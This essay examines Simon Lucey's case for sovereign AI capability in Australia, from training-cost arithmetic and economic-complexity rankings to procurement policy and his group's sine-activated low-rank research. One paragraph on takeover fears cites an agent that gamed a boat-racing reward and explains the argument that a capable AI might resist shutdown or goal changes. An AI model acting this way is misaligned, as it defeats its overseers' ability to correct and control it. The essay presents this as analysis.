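# Simon Lucey's case for sovereign AI capability in Australia

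## Lucey's argument before ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

Simon Lucey is an Australian computer scientist who led the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML), a research institute at the University of Adelaide, from 2020 until September 2026, when he stepped down to start a new AI venture (Adelaide University, *AIML Director steps down, moves into new venture*, 2026). In those years he argued in public that Australia should create artificial intelligence and not only buy it from abroad. His reasons were economic and strategic. He thought that a country that relies on exporting raw materials needs other things to sell, and that defence and cybersecurity were coming to depend on AI. In *Innovation needs to create value*, Lucey (2024) worried that Australia was "too comfortable with becoming AI adopters, and not AI creators". In shorthand, a country that creates AI is an AI maker, and one that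 only adopts AI made elsewhere is an AI taker.

Lucey works in computer vision, the branch of AI that gets machines to interpret images. He received his PhD from the Queensland University of Technology in 2003 and taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 2005 to 2009, according to his author profile at The Conversation. He then spent five years at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, before returning to Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. From 2017 he was also principal scientist at Argo AI, a self-driving car company. He held that job until 2022, according to his University of Adelaide staff profile, *Professor Simon Lucey*, so it overlapped with his first two years in Adelaide.

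Lucey arrived at AIML in October 2020 as co-director alongside Anton van den Hengel. He told Keenihan (2020), in *Prof Simon Lucey brings academic brilliance plus industry know-how*, that Pittsburgh had become a technology city and that Adelaide could do the same if it gathered a "critical mass of people working on the same problem". The state government already backed AIML, and a federally funded A$20 million Centre for Augmented Reasoning was about to open there. Google, Uber, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon all had offices in Pittsburgh, and Lucey hoped that talent would draw "all the big names" to Adelaide too. So the national capability he had in mind in 2020 left plenty of room for foreign companies. A foreign laboratory in Adelaide would give Australia jobs and skilled people, though the parent company would own what the laboratory made.

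### Models, compute and the meanings of "sovereign"

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the computer repeatedly makes a prediction from data, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Inference is running the finished model on new input. Both use compute, the processing power that engineers count in arithmetic operations or chip-hours. Training needs a large amount of compute before anyone can use the model, while inference needs a little for every question.

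A foundation model is a large model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model trained on text is a large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) or the models behind ChatGPT. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run the model on their own machines.

Sovereign AI capability is a country's ability to build, run and control the AI it depends on without another country's permission. People differ on how much of this they require. Some mean only that data stays on servers inside the country, even if a foreign company owns the servers and the model. Others mean that the country owns the compute, so that it can keep running a downloaded open-weight model after the foreign maker withdraws it, though it has no right to the next version. A more demanding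 meaning is that Australians train the models themselves, probably on imported chips, and so choose the data and the behaviour. Some people mean having enough experts at home to build, adapt or inspect whatever AI the country uses.

Tanya Monro, then Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, called for a specialist workforce, local research, well-managed data holdings and "access to sufficient computing capacity", which is a weaker demand than ownership, in *How can Australia build sovereign capability in AI* (2022). She also counted the adoption and continuous upgrading of AI as part of sovereign capability. Lucey wrote of "developing our own AI" in the same collection but did not define sovereign capability.

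### The May 2022 speech and the price of GPT-3

On 12 May 2022 Lucey told the Technology in Government conference that the Australian government was spending too little on AI. *Australian Govt. not sufficiently investing enough in artificial intelligence* (Arboleda, 2022) reports him saying that before his appointment he had found Adelaide consistently near the top of global rankings for AI research, and that virtually nobody in Australian government, universities or industry knew it. He said there was "no way Australia can outspend the US or China", but that the quality of its research departments put it in a position most countries would envy. Public investment, he said, would attract foreign investment.

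AIML's research strength was real but narrow. In 2020 Keenihan put it fourth in the world for computer vision, and in 2022 the university placed it in the top five. Neither ranking was about language models, and the obstacle Lucey went on to describe was the cost of training one. He said GPT-3 cost an estimated US$4.6 million just to train, "the budget of a seed round for a small company" (a seed round is a start-up's first outside investment).

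Arboleda's report gives no source for that figure. It matches an estimate by Chuan Li of Lambda, a company that rents out chips for AI, and anyone can rebuild it. A standard rule of thumb for the operations needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments into which developers cut the text. The six comes from two steps. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, which makes four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and its training used 300 billion tokens, so:

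6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, starts from almost the same number, 3.14 × 10²³. He assumes a V100, a graphics chip from Nvidia, running at 28 trillion operations per second, and a rental price of US$1.50 per hour, the lowest he could find for a three-year reservation:

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹³ per second) ≈ 1.12 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 3.115 million chip-hours

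3.115 million × US$1.50 ≈ US$4.67 million

Li puts this at US$4.6 million. The work would take one chip about 355 years, or a thousand chips about 130 days if it divided perfectly.

The estimate is the rental price of a single training run, not OpenAI's actual bill, and it leaves out salaries, data collection and failed attempts. It also assumes a theoretical speed that real programs seldom reach, so the cost would be higher in practice. But Li notes that the V100's specialised circuits can run some language models at up to twice the speed he assumed, which would cut the cost to roughly US$2.3 million. The order of magnitude is probably right. A small firm could not avoid the cost by training slowly on one machine, because the parameters alone take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the largest single graphics chip Li considered had 48 gigabytes of memory.

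The sum was not large for a government. At the May 2022 exchange rate it was about A$6.6 million, a third of what the federal government had put into the Centre for Augmented Reasoning. Lucey used the figure to illustrate an "unevenness" between big technology firms and small and medium ones. It supports that claim, but it does not show that Australia as a country was unable to train a GPT-3. Keeping up afterwards would have been harder. Li estimated that the largest language models were growing at least tenfold every year, and GPT-3 was already two years old in 2022. Arboleda does not report Lucey calling for Australia to try to match these models.

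Australian firms also depended on OpenAI for access to GPT-3. Microsoft had held an exclusive licence to the underlying model since 2020, and everyone else sent text to OpenAI's servers and received text back. An Australian firm could use GPT-3 cheaply, but it could not inspect the model, alter it or keep a copy.

### Economic complexity

Lucey first argued for AI on economic grounds. "Australia is a low-complexity economy," he told the website The Brilliant after joining AIML. "We only really create a couple of things." In the 2022 speech he said that heavy investment reached only a few sectors, and that Australia should back technologies that "cut through sectors". AI fits that description because it is software. In *What opportunities does AI present for Australia?*, Lucey (2022) pointed out that agricultural research normally needs several growing seasons to prove itself, whereas a new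 algorithm can reach a farm as fast as it can be downloaded.

Complexity here refers to the economic complexity index, which starts from a table of countries and products. A country gets a 1 for a product if that product's share of the country's exports is at least as large as its share of world exports, and a 0 otherwise. The sum of a country's row is its diversity, and the sum of a product's column is the number of countries that export it competitively. The index then uses both totals in a circular definition, in which a country's complexity is proportional to the average complexity of its products, and a product's complexity is proportional to the average complexity of the countries that export it. The solution is an eigenvector (the one for the second-largest eigenvalue of a matrix linking countries through shared products), which statisticians rescale so that the average country scores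 zero. Countries score well by exporting many things that few others can make. Exporting iron ore adds little to a country's score because many of the countries that export it export few sophisticated goods.

In his 2024 essay, Lucey wrote that Australia ranked 79th in the world for economic complexity, behind Chile and Kazakhstan. That was the rank for 2019, according to the University of Sydney's *Going for gold in economic complexity* (2021). A newer figure would have strengthened his case. In Harvard University's version of the index, Australia fell from 55th in 1995 to 93rd of 133 countries by July 2023, according to *Harvard’s Economic Complexity ranking shows Australia’s luck is running out* (2023) by the Advanced Manufacturing Growth Centre (AMGC), an industry body. By 2025 it ranked 105th of 145. In February 2026 it jumped to about 74th, ahead of Chile, but AMGC's *Harvard’s recalibrated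 Economic Complexity Index* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to a change in Harvard's method.

A country's rank can also change for reasons that have little to do with the country itself. *Australia's economic complexity ranking now behind Uganda*, by How, reported that Australia fell from 91st to 93rd in a year even though its score rose slightly, from −0.56 to −0.55. Still, Australia ranks far below countries with similar incomes on any version of the ranking, and Harvard's researchers therefore expect slow growth of 1.2 per cent a year to 2034.

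The index Lucey cited is a poor guide to whether Australia should build AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *What do international indicators say about innovation?* warns that export-based rankings capture services badly and give no credit for sophisticated production methods, such as those used in Australian mines. These rankings also miss most software, so Australia could become very good at machine learning and hardly move in them. *The Software Complexity of Nations* (Juhász, Wachs and colleagues, 2024) builds a separate index from the programming languages that each country's open-source developers use, and finds that it helps explain differences in income per head that trade, patents and research do not. This gives Lucey some support, because it suggests that skill in software matters to prosperity. Even an index made for AI can be limited by its reliance on exports.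 *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Jeong, 2026) measures exports of 103 goods that AI relies on, ranks Japan first for 2023, and cautions that the result is not a comprehensive measure of national AI performance.

Australia already does well at research, which is a harder problem for the inference. The department notes that Australia ranks 4th of 123 countries in an index that applies the complexity method to scientific publications, while it then ranked 105th on Harvard's exports index. If good research were enough to diversify exports, the two ranks would be much closer. The gap suggests that Australia's weakness is in turning research into products. Lucey partly agreed. He told The Brilliant that scientific excellence had to produce "tangible outcomes for everyday Australians", and in his 2024 essay he called for researchers to split their time between university and company, and for governments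 to buy a set share of their AI from domestic suppliers. These measures address that weakness, but they would apply to technologies other than AI as well.

Much of what Lucey promised from AI would not widen Australia's range of exports. Optimised freight, cheaper wheat and better yield predictions make existing industries more efficient, and an AI taker could get most of those gains by buying the software. His 2022 essay bears on economic complexity only in its discussion of manufacturing, where he wanted Australian firms to develop products "with AI embedded in them" for world markets. *Australia remains low on Harvard Economic Complexity Index*, in Food & Drink Business, reports that Harvard's researchers looked at Australia's existing exports and named different candidates for diversification, industrial machinery and organic chemicals. AI might well help with both, but companies would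 have to build the factories first.

The department also takes a more favourable view of adoption than Lucey does. It considers absorbing foreign ideas a strength of the Australian system, and says few businesses name access to technology as a barrier to innovation. But in 2023 Australia paid A$13.4 billion for other countries' intellectual property and earned A$7.9 billion from its own. In 2014 it paid almost four times what it earned.

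### The April 2022 report and national security

A month before the speech, AIML had published *Artificial intelligence: Your Questions Answered* with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank. The collection had 16 authors, including Monro and a senator. AIML and ASPI presented it in the context of AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States had announced in September 2021. The University of Adelaide's release *Tech and defence experts call to build ‘AI Australia’* (2022) summarised the authors' common message that Australia had to commit to a sovereign AI research and innovation capability or fall behind. The release also quotes van den Hengel's separate concern that people had handed their data to "essentially three companies" whose algorithms mainly recommend things to buy.

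Lucey's economic essay in the collection opens with the sentence "Building sovereign AI capability is vital for Australia." He drew one lesson from the pandemic, when shortages showed governments the risk of relying on overseas manufacturers for strategic goods, and another from China, which was punishing Australian farm exporters over diplomatic quarrels. He wrote that mining, space and defence increasingly relied on AI, so Australia needed its own capabilities in those fields. The Chinese case is the better analogy. Masks and medicines ran short because factories could not make enough of them, but a supplier can copy software at almost no cost, so the danger with foreign AI is that somebody refuses access.

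In a companion essay, *What’s artificial intelligence and what benefits does it deliver?*, Lucey (2022) wrote that "critical sovereign capabilities" in cybersecurity, defence, homeland security and the response to disinformation increasingly depended on AI. He saw a "global arms race" in all of them, in which "a difference of 5% in performance can have existential consequences". He argued that Australia could not compete in large weapons, but could and should develop a globally competitive AI sector focused on security, which would be essential in asymmetric warfare (conflict between very unequal forces).

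Lucey gives no source for the 5 per cent and does not say what it is 5 per cent of. Taken at face value, the claim supports buying from allies as much as building at home. If small differences in performance decide conflicts, a country should want the best system available, which is a reason to buy from an ally whose system is more than 5 per cent better than the local one. To justify building at home, Lucey also needs to show that allies keep their best systems to themselves or might withhold them in a crisis. The lesson he took from the pandemic is close to this premise, but he does not connect the two arguments.

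He also said that excelling in AI "requires significant new investment", but did not name a sum. In *Why must Australia invest in AI research and development?*, another contributor, Schubert, listed C$125 million for Canada's 2017 national strategy, nearly £1 billion that Britain put into AI research in 2018, and about US$5 billion that the US government spent on AI projects in 2020.

Lucey took up sovereignty before the chatbot boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more than seven months after the report. He had not yet connected sovereignty with language models in particular. His two essays mention GPT-3 once, as an example of software that can write human-like text and computer code, and neither asks for an Australian equivalent. His remarks about the values inside such models and the scale needed to build them date from 2023.

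## Lucey's argument after ChatGPT, 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT gave Lucey a widely known example of AI that Australians had not built. In 2023 he and 13 other AI and robotics researchers, calling themselves the Kingston AI Group, published an open letter that asked for a national AI strategy and Australian-owned AI companies. Riley's *Australia risks ceding sovereign control to foreign interests on AI* quotes the letter's warning that a shortage of AI workers would "weaken our sovereign control in key industry sectors". Commenting on the letter in Deakin University's *Australia can be a world leader in AI by 2030* (2023), Lucey said that if "we don't build our own AI", foreign firms could disrupt Australian industries as Uber had disrupted taxis. Australians would still have local jobs serving local customers, "but all the profits will go overseas". In the same article, van den Hengel called for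 "our own national AI".

The Uber comparison only partly fits. Passengers and drivers attract each other, so one ride-hailing company can dominate a whole city. A business that pays for a language model's output can change supplier much more easily, and competition between suppliers leaves more of the profit with the customer. Australia also had its own taxi apps, such as GoCatch in Sydney, but Uber still beat them.

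### Values and a seat at the table

In September 2023 Lucey made an argument that does not depend on profits. "It would be catastrophic for Australia to leave AI up to other countries," he told *Lumen*, a magazine of the University of Adelaide. He expected AI to permeate "how we work, how we consume media, even how democracies run". Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. AI will shape work, media and politics in every country that uses it.
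2. The people who develop an AI system put some of their values into it.
3. A country that takes no part in developing AI has no say over those values.
4. Australia wants its values to last, so it must take part.

Lucey did not state the second premise, but it is plausible because developers choose the training text, pay people to rate the model's answers and decide what it should refuse to do. He came close to stating the third when he said that Australian voices would go unheard without "a seat at the table with respect to innovation of AI".

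That third premise is the doubtful one. Lucey's example was social media, which he called "a bit of a catastrophe" for social democracy. Australia's experience fits his argument, since it suffered the harm and built none of the big platforms. But the United States suffered it too, despite building most of them, so having the industry at home does not give a country control over what the products do to public life. Australia has also legislated on platforms it does not own, passing a law in 2024 to keep children under 16 off them.

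Regulation can do the same for AI up to a point. A government can ban a use, demand tests or keep a product off the market. It cannot make a foreign company build what Australians need, and a company may leave a small market rather than follow an expensive rule. Government buyers can also write conditions into their contracts, or download an open-weight model and train it further on Australian material, which costs far less than starting from nothing. The Kingston AI Group wrote that even with the best regulation in the world, a country without an industry or experts leaves its "economic future" to others. That may be true, but it concerns income rather than values.

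"Australia has amplified itself as a middle power by leading through alliances," Lucey told *Lumen*, and he wanted legal guardrails, with help from allies. On this account, Australia gains influence through other countries, which listen to it because of its technical strength. Few people would dispute this, but it is a weaker claim than the third premise. Officials who negotiate a standard or test a foreign model need experts at home, and a country can have experts without making a frontier model. Lucey was one such expert, and in early 2024 the government named him to a temporary expert group on AI, which sat from 2 February to 30 June, FST Media reported. An Australian model, by contrast, would spread Australian values only if people chose to use it over ChatGPT.

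### More data and more computers

Lucey also told *Lumen* that the models of 2017–18 had "remained remarkably similar" to those of 2023, but that the amount of data and computing had changed dramatically. He suggested this was why GPT-4 could pass the bar exam when GPT-3 perhaps could not. He was broadly right about the design, since nearly all large language models descend from the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. But he left out changes in training. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, tuned on human ratings, to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

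If progress comes mostly from scale, a country that cannot outspend others has a problem. By the rule of thumb for GPT-3, ten times the parameters and ten times the text need a hundred times the compute. At the same rental price per chip-hour, Li's estimate for GPT-3 becomes:

10 × 10 × US$4.6 million = US$460 million

Cheaper chips lower the cost, but rivals can buy them too. A caption in the *Lumen* interview puts the cost of one OpenAI supercomputer at $1 billion. The seat at the table that Lucey wanted was therefore getting more expensive, for the reason he gave.

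His observation is also grounds for hope, because if the basic design is public and stable, a newcomer needs money more than secret knowledge, and somebody who finds a more efficient design could overtake richer rivals. Lucey pointed out that a 17-year-old in South Australia needs about 75 hours of practice to drive, while autonomous cars had practised for millions of hours and still could not drive like a human. He said AIML aimed to get AI to learn as people do.

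### Creators, adopters and business research

Lucey made his practical proposals in an essay for *Responsible AI*, a collection that AIML and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) published in November 2023. The essay, which AIML reprinted in January 2024, contains his warning about AI adopters and creators. He drew nearly the same contrast at the launch, where he called for "being AI creators, not just AI users", according to ProcessOnline's *Australia is at an AI inflection point* (2023). In the essay he also complained about big companies that wait for others to develop AI abroad and then buy it "off the shelf". He wrote about companies and products in general and did not ask for a national language model.

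His main evidence is that the average company in the ASX 200, the 200 leading companies on the Australian stock exchange, spends 3 per cent of its revenue on research and development (R&D), half the OECD average. His endnote for this figure cites a newspaper story from March 2023. The figure is hard to check because many companies do not publish their R&D spending. Howard, Pantano and Begley (2024), in *Where is Australia’s Business R&D Investment Scorecard?*, found that only 353 Australian-based companies, out of about 2,200 on the exchange, reported any R&D in 2022–23. Telstra, Qantas and the four big banks reported none in their accounts, though a European scoreboard lists R&D for Telstra and some of the banks.

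The average also depends on how it is calculated. Howard's *Towards 3% R&D* gives R&D in the ASX 200 as 11.4 per cent of revenue in technology, 9.6 per cent in health and 0.55 per cent in manufacturing. The simple average is 7.2 per cent. Dividing combined R&D by combined revenue gives 5.2 per cent, which is lower because manufacturers account for more than half of the revenue.

Lucey's "half" does hold for business R&D as a share of GDP. Australia's was 0.9 per cent in 2023–24, the same as in 2017–18, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Research and Experimental Development, Businesses, Australia* (2025). The OECD average is 1.99 per cent, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *National productivity won’t be boosted with flatlining business investment in R&D*. Large companies are a particular weakness. They do 45 per cent of business R&D in Australia, compared with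 an OECD average of 61 per cent, according to the consultancy Mandala (2025).

Part of the reason is Australia's mix of industries. Howard notes that most of the largest companies are in finance, retail and resources, which report little R&D. A country with that mix would have a low total even if each bank and miner spent as much as its foreign rivals. This supports Lucey's case for new industries but makes his criticism of existing companies less fair. Not all of them waited, either. Business R&D on AI rose from A$276.3 million in 2021–22 to A$668.3 million in 2023–24, according to Insurance Business' *AI push drives $24.4bn surge in Australian R&D spending*, though that was still under 3 per cent of all business R&D.

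### Hybrid posts

One of Lucey's remedies was the hybrid post, in which a researcher supervises research at a university for part of the week and runs a company's applied AI laboratory for the rest. The company can pay a salary that a public university cannot match. The university keeps a researcher who might otherwise leave, and the students work on real problems and meet future employers. Lucey knew the arrangement from his years with Argo AI. He thought it suited AI because new algorithms need little physical infrastructure and can quickly become products.

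He also praised Stanford University, where companies pay a small membership fee for access to researchers and students, and asked why Australia's top companies showed so little interest. This lack of interest is also a problem for hybrid posts, which need companies with AI laboratories. If only foreign companies have them, the inventions go abroad. The two employers also have to agree on who owns an idea and whether a student may publish it. A post also depends on the company staying in business, and Argo AI shut down in October 2022.

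### The government as a customer

Lucey also wanted state and federal governments to buy "a certain percentage" of their AI from domestic suppliers, though he did not say what percentage. Each department would presumably spend that share of its annual AI budget with Australian firms. A young company would benefit from both the income and having a well-known customer to show to prospective ones.

Andrew Charlton, a federal assistant minister, has cited Harrison.ai as an example of what an early customer can do. The Australian medical AI company got its start when an Australian radiology network took the risk of becoming an early customer, which brought it revenue, clinical validation and training data. But the network was a private buyer that liked the product, whereas officials with a quota have to buy something local even if they don't like it, and may end up with worse software at a higher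 price.

They would also need a definition of "Australian". Hall & Wilcox's *Commonwealth Procurement Rules* explains that the federal purchasing rules now require at least 50 per cent Australian ownership, Australian tax residency and a principal place of business in the country. A quota based on this definition could reward the adopters Lucey was complaining about, because a local firm that resells an American model could qualify, while an Amazon-owned laboratory in Adelaide would not, even if its staff wrote all the software there.

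Trade agreements further limit local preference. Since 17 November 2025, federal departments have had to invite only Australian businesses for most purchases below A$125,000, unless they buy from a panel of existing suppliers, according to the Department of Finance's *The Commonwealth Procurement Rules are changing* (2025). Gallagher's *Australian businesses boosted by procurement prioritisation* (2025) put the value of the affected contracts, across all goods and services, at almost A$2 billion a year. Above the threshold, a second set of rules normally applies. These rules reflect Australia's free trade agreements and, as HWL Ebsworth's *Commonwealth procurement updates* (2025) notes, include the requirement not to discriminate. A quota on all AI spending would conflict with them because the big contracts are above the threshold.

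A quota for small and medium firms would have a better chance. Departments may already make purchases of up to A$500,000 from such firms without following the second set of rules, according to the Department of Finance's *Which CPRs apply to my procurement* (2025). The trade-policy site Djaghe reports that all of Australia's agreements exclude "any form of preference" for small and medium firms, so the government may have room to raise that limit. This would suit Lucey, who credited such firms with much of the past decade's AI innovation, but a company would lose the preference once it grew. Under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, Australia also kept the right to restrict where suppliers store and process sensitive government data, but a foreign company can meet that condition with servers in Sydney.

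Lucey's precedent for the quota was California in the early 1980s, where tax credits "saw Apple put computers into 9,000 public schools". The state gave any company that donated computers to schools a tax credit worth 25 per cent of their market value, rather than buying the computers itself. *9,250 Apples for the teacher* (Uston 1983) reports that Apple offered each eligible school, public or private, a package with a retail value of US$2,364, or over US$21 million across all the schools. The computers would cost Apple about US$5.2 million and the tax credit would return about US$4 million, leaving the company about US$1 million out of pocket.

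By the end of the scheme, schools had received 9,000 Apples, 640 Hewlett-Packards, 420 IBMs and a few hundred machines from other makers, according to Education Week's *Computers Column* (1985). The scheme did give Apple a foothold, but Apple already had a finished product, about 170 dealers in the state and a large tax bill to set the credit against. Google or Microsoft could use such a credit immediately, but an Australian start-up without profits would gain nothing from it unless the government paid it out in cash.

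Lucey was also one of 11 contributors to a more expensive proposal in the same collection, a Kingston AI Group essay on how Australia should spend A$1 billion on AI research and development. They wanted a network of research centres at leading universities with budgets for five to ten years, shared national datasets, computing for researchers and more AI education. For comparison, they cited about A$100 million for quantum and AI technologies in the 2023–24 federal budget and more than A$500 million that Canada had committed to AI in 2021.

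### Takeover fears and jobs

Lucey did not think AI would try to take over the world. He told *Lumen* that people imagine what they would do if they were superintelligent, and he called their answer "a human projection". He worried more about people using AI for the wrong things. He considered ChatGPT good for drafting a letter to a student but dangerous as an adviser on one's love life. He wanted a human to stay in charge of high-risk decisions, such as those in surgery. He also supported guardrails and alignment research, which tries to make AI act in line with human values, but he opposed a halt because "the world isn't going to stop, nor are bad actors".

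However, the usual argument for takeover risk does not assume that AI has human motives. Training can give a system a goal that its developers did not intend. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and keep hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a capable system, whatever its goal, will usually achieve more of it if nobody switches the system off or changes the goal, and if it has more money and compute. It could therefore resist control without any pride or love of power. This does not establish how likely a takeover is, but it does mean that a lack of human ambition would not prevent one. Lucey's support for alignment research makes more sense on this view than on his own.

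Lucey called fears of job losses "largely unfounded". He expected AI to affect office work before manual work, because robots still struggle to pick up unfamiliar objects, but he thought it could create more jobs than it destroyed. He argued that ageing countries would need the extra productivity, and that automation could bring back factories that had left in search of cheap labour. An automated factory employs fewer people than the one that left, however, which weakens the last point. He did take some losses seriously, saying that Australia had to invest in AI "just so we can tread water" and not lose jobs to countries that did invest.

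The first years after the interview were a poor test of his forecast. Only 1 per cent of Australian businesses used AI in 2022–23, and 12 per cent did in 2024–25, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2026). Steady employment would therefore be weak evidence of what happens when most firms use it. But adoption rose quickly, which counts against his view that people had overestimated the pace of disruption. Companies can also cut office work by not hiring graduates, so a count of layoffs would understate the effect.

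### The Gillard lecture and the Responsible AI Research Centre

On 29 October 2024 the former prime minister Julia Gillard asked Lucey whether Australia could be at the forefront of AI. He replied that Australia might not match other countries' resources but could get "more bang for our buck" from responsible AI, foundational AI and AI for science, according to the University of Adelaide's *‘AI is the technology of the century’* (2024). Foundational AI is research into why neural networks work and how to reduce the data, energy and compute they need. Lucey's advice to the prime minister was to think of AI as an investment. "No previous technology has needed to rely on Australian data, but AI does," he said, calling this "a sovereign issue, not just an economic one".

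The claim about data is too broad. OpenAI trained GPT-3 without asking Australia for data, and weather forecasting relied on Australian measurements long before AI did. The claim is more convincing for particular uses, such as medicine, where a developer may need records that only Australian hospitals hold. *AIML heads to Canberra* (Eichler, 2023) reported that van den Hengel had said in May 2023 that overseas companies were coming to mine the country's health data, which he wanted Australia to treat like its other natural resources. Such data gives Australia something to bargain with, but if Australia only sells the data, it will repeat the "dig and ship" habit that Lucey criticised in mining.

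Six weeks after the lecture, AIML and CSIRO opened the Responsible AI Research Centre in Adelaide, with Lucey as interim director. The university put in A$10 million, and CSIRO and the state government A$5 million each, according to InDaily's *Australian research centre launched to tackle responsible AI* (2024). The researchers were to work on tracing AI-generated content to trusted sources, on systems that can identify the limits of their knowledge, on safety in robots and on AI that can model cause and effect. Deputy Premier Susan Close said at the launch that Australia had to produce AI and not just consume it. Lucey argued that some sectors had avoided AI over doubts about its safety and reliability. "Safeguards alone are not enough; we also need innovation," he said in the University of Adelaide's *Responsible AI focus for new research centre* (2024). For A$20 million, a small part of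 the cost of a frontier model, the centre could train people to find faults in foreign systems and give Australia some of the influence he had asked for in *Lumen*.

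## Foundational AI as a cheaper route, 2025 and 2026

Lucey set out his case for foundational AI in a public talk in Adelaide on 6 August 2025. According to the abstract, ATSE's *Why Foundational AI Matters!* (2025), researchers still poorly understand the core principles of the neural networks behind all modern AI. These networks are prone to bias and hallucination (confident false output), and they consume enormous amounts of energy, data and compute. Better understanding should produce methods that need less data and power, which companies and governments want because they are trying to cut emissions while making AI more capable. Lucey concluded that foundational AI offers "a cost-effective way for Australia to take a leading role", and that investing in it would strengthen "unique sovereign AI capabilities".

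Foundational AI research usually produces a paper, some code and a set of measurements, often using a model that somebody else trained. It is different from building foundation models, and a country could lead the world in it without owning one. InnovationAus' *$20m AI research centre set up in South Australia* confused the two when it described the Responsible AI Research Centre as "building foundational models", which was not among the centre's research themes.

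Lucey's argument works only if this kind of research makes AI cheaper and Australia gains something by funding it that it would not get by reading other people's papers.

### The sine method

One method from Lucey's own group gives a good idea of what foundational research can save. Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Learning with Sine-Activated Low-Rank Matrices*, a paper Lucey co-wrote, start from a common way of shrinking a neural network. Most of a network's parameters sit in weight matrices, which are tables of numbers that multiply the input at each layer. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has 1,000,000 parameters. A rank-10 factorisation replaces it with the product of a tall matrix U, which has 10 columns, and a wide matrix Vᵀ, which has 10 rows:

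1,000 × 10 + 10 × 1,000 = 20,000 parameters

This cuts the number of parameters by 98 per cent, but it also lowers the rank, which is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows. The product UVᵀ still has 1,000 rows, but each is a combination of the same 10, so its rank is at most 10. The original matrix could have had a rank of 1,000. A low-rank layer can detect fewer independent patterns in its input, which usually reduces accuracy.

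Ji and colleagues take the sine of every entry in the product:

new matrix = sin(ω × UVᵀ) ÷ g

Here ω sets the frequency of the sine wave and g is a scaling factor. Both stay fixed during training, so there are still 20,000 parameters to learn.

A small example shows why the rank goes up. If U is the column (1, 2) and Vᵀ is the row (1, 2), their product has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1. With ω = 1 and g = 1, taking the sine of each entry changes the rows to (0.84, 0.91) and (0.91, −0.76). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is now 2. The frequency ω matters because the sine of a small number is almost the number itself, so with ω = 0.1 the second row would still be almost twice the first.

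The sine restores rank without replacing the 980,000 missing parameters, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their matrices can match the rank of full ones and still be less accurate. The plain factorisation also saves arithmetic, because a computer can multiply an input by Vᵀ and then by U, which takes 20,000 multiplications instead of a million. The sine removes that saving because the computer has to work out all million entries first, so the method saves only storage.

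The case for the method depends on experiments, because the theory gives it little support. Ji and colleagues prove a lower bound on the new rank, but if the matrix has no zeros, the bound is never more than π/3 divided by the number of entries. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix that is about one millionth, and any matrix with a non-zero entry already has a rank of at least 1.

### What the experiments found

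The main language test was fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The standard cheap method, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a low-rank update to add to them. Ji and colleagues put the sine into that update and fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. These are the average scores on eight tests of commonsense reasoning:

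| Rank | Parameters trained | LoRA | LoRA with sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.1 million | 80.04 | 83.61 |
| 8 | 14.2 million | 80.79 | 83.66 |
| 16 | 28.3 million | 82.90 | 84.35 |
| 32 | 56.6 million | 80.82 | 83.56 |

With the sine, LoRA with 7.1 million parameters beat the best result for plain LoRA, which needed four times as many. The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. Plain LoRA scored 72 on one of the eight tests at rank 8, but above 91 on that test at every other rank. If it had scored 94 at rank 8, its average would have been 83.5 and the gap would almost have vanished. The researchers also tuned ω, a setting that plain LoRA does not have, for the best results. When they added the sine to DoRA, a stronger method, the gain was 1.4 points at rank 8 and only 0.1 at rank 32.

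Adding the sine increased fine-tuning time from about six hours to about seven, and memory use at rank 8 from 55 gigabytes to 72.

The saving is clearer when somebody has to store or send many updates for the same model. In *Compressing Sine-Activated Low-Rank Adapters through Post-Training Quantization*, Gordon, Ji and colleagues (2025) rounded the trained numbers to 5 bits each instead of 16. A rounded rank-8 update with the sine scored 78.1 and took up 9.1 megabytes, while an unrounded one without the sine scored 78.0 and took up 27.1. But the user also needs Llama itself, which is about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so with one update the total falls by only roughly 0.1 per cent. Without rounding, plain LoRA scored slightly higher than the sine version at ranks 1 and 16.

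Other work by the group is closer to what Lucey promised, because it tries to make training itself faster. Training normally starts from random weights. In *Conditioned Initialization for Attention*, Saratchandran and Lucey (2026) instead start part of a transformer from matrices that stretch all directions of the input equally. Their mathematics suggested that this would make training more stable, though they note that it only improves an upper bound on the quantity they care about. All five kinds of image model they trained this way ended up more accurate than with the usual random start. The change is simple to apply, but each of these models has fewer than 100 million parameters, and gains on small models do not always carry over to large ones.

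Foundational research can make AI cheaper, but the savings so far are modest and specific. Fine-tuning with the sine method also requires a foundation model, so an Australian bank that fine-tuned Llama this way would still rely on Meta for new versions.

### DeepSeek and published methods

Much larger savings are possible. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight language model that rivalled the best American ones on many reasoning tests. R1 was built on an earlier model, V3, which DeepSeek reported had cost US$5.576 million to train, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of US$2 per hour. That is close to Li's estimate for GPT-3, a far weaker model.

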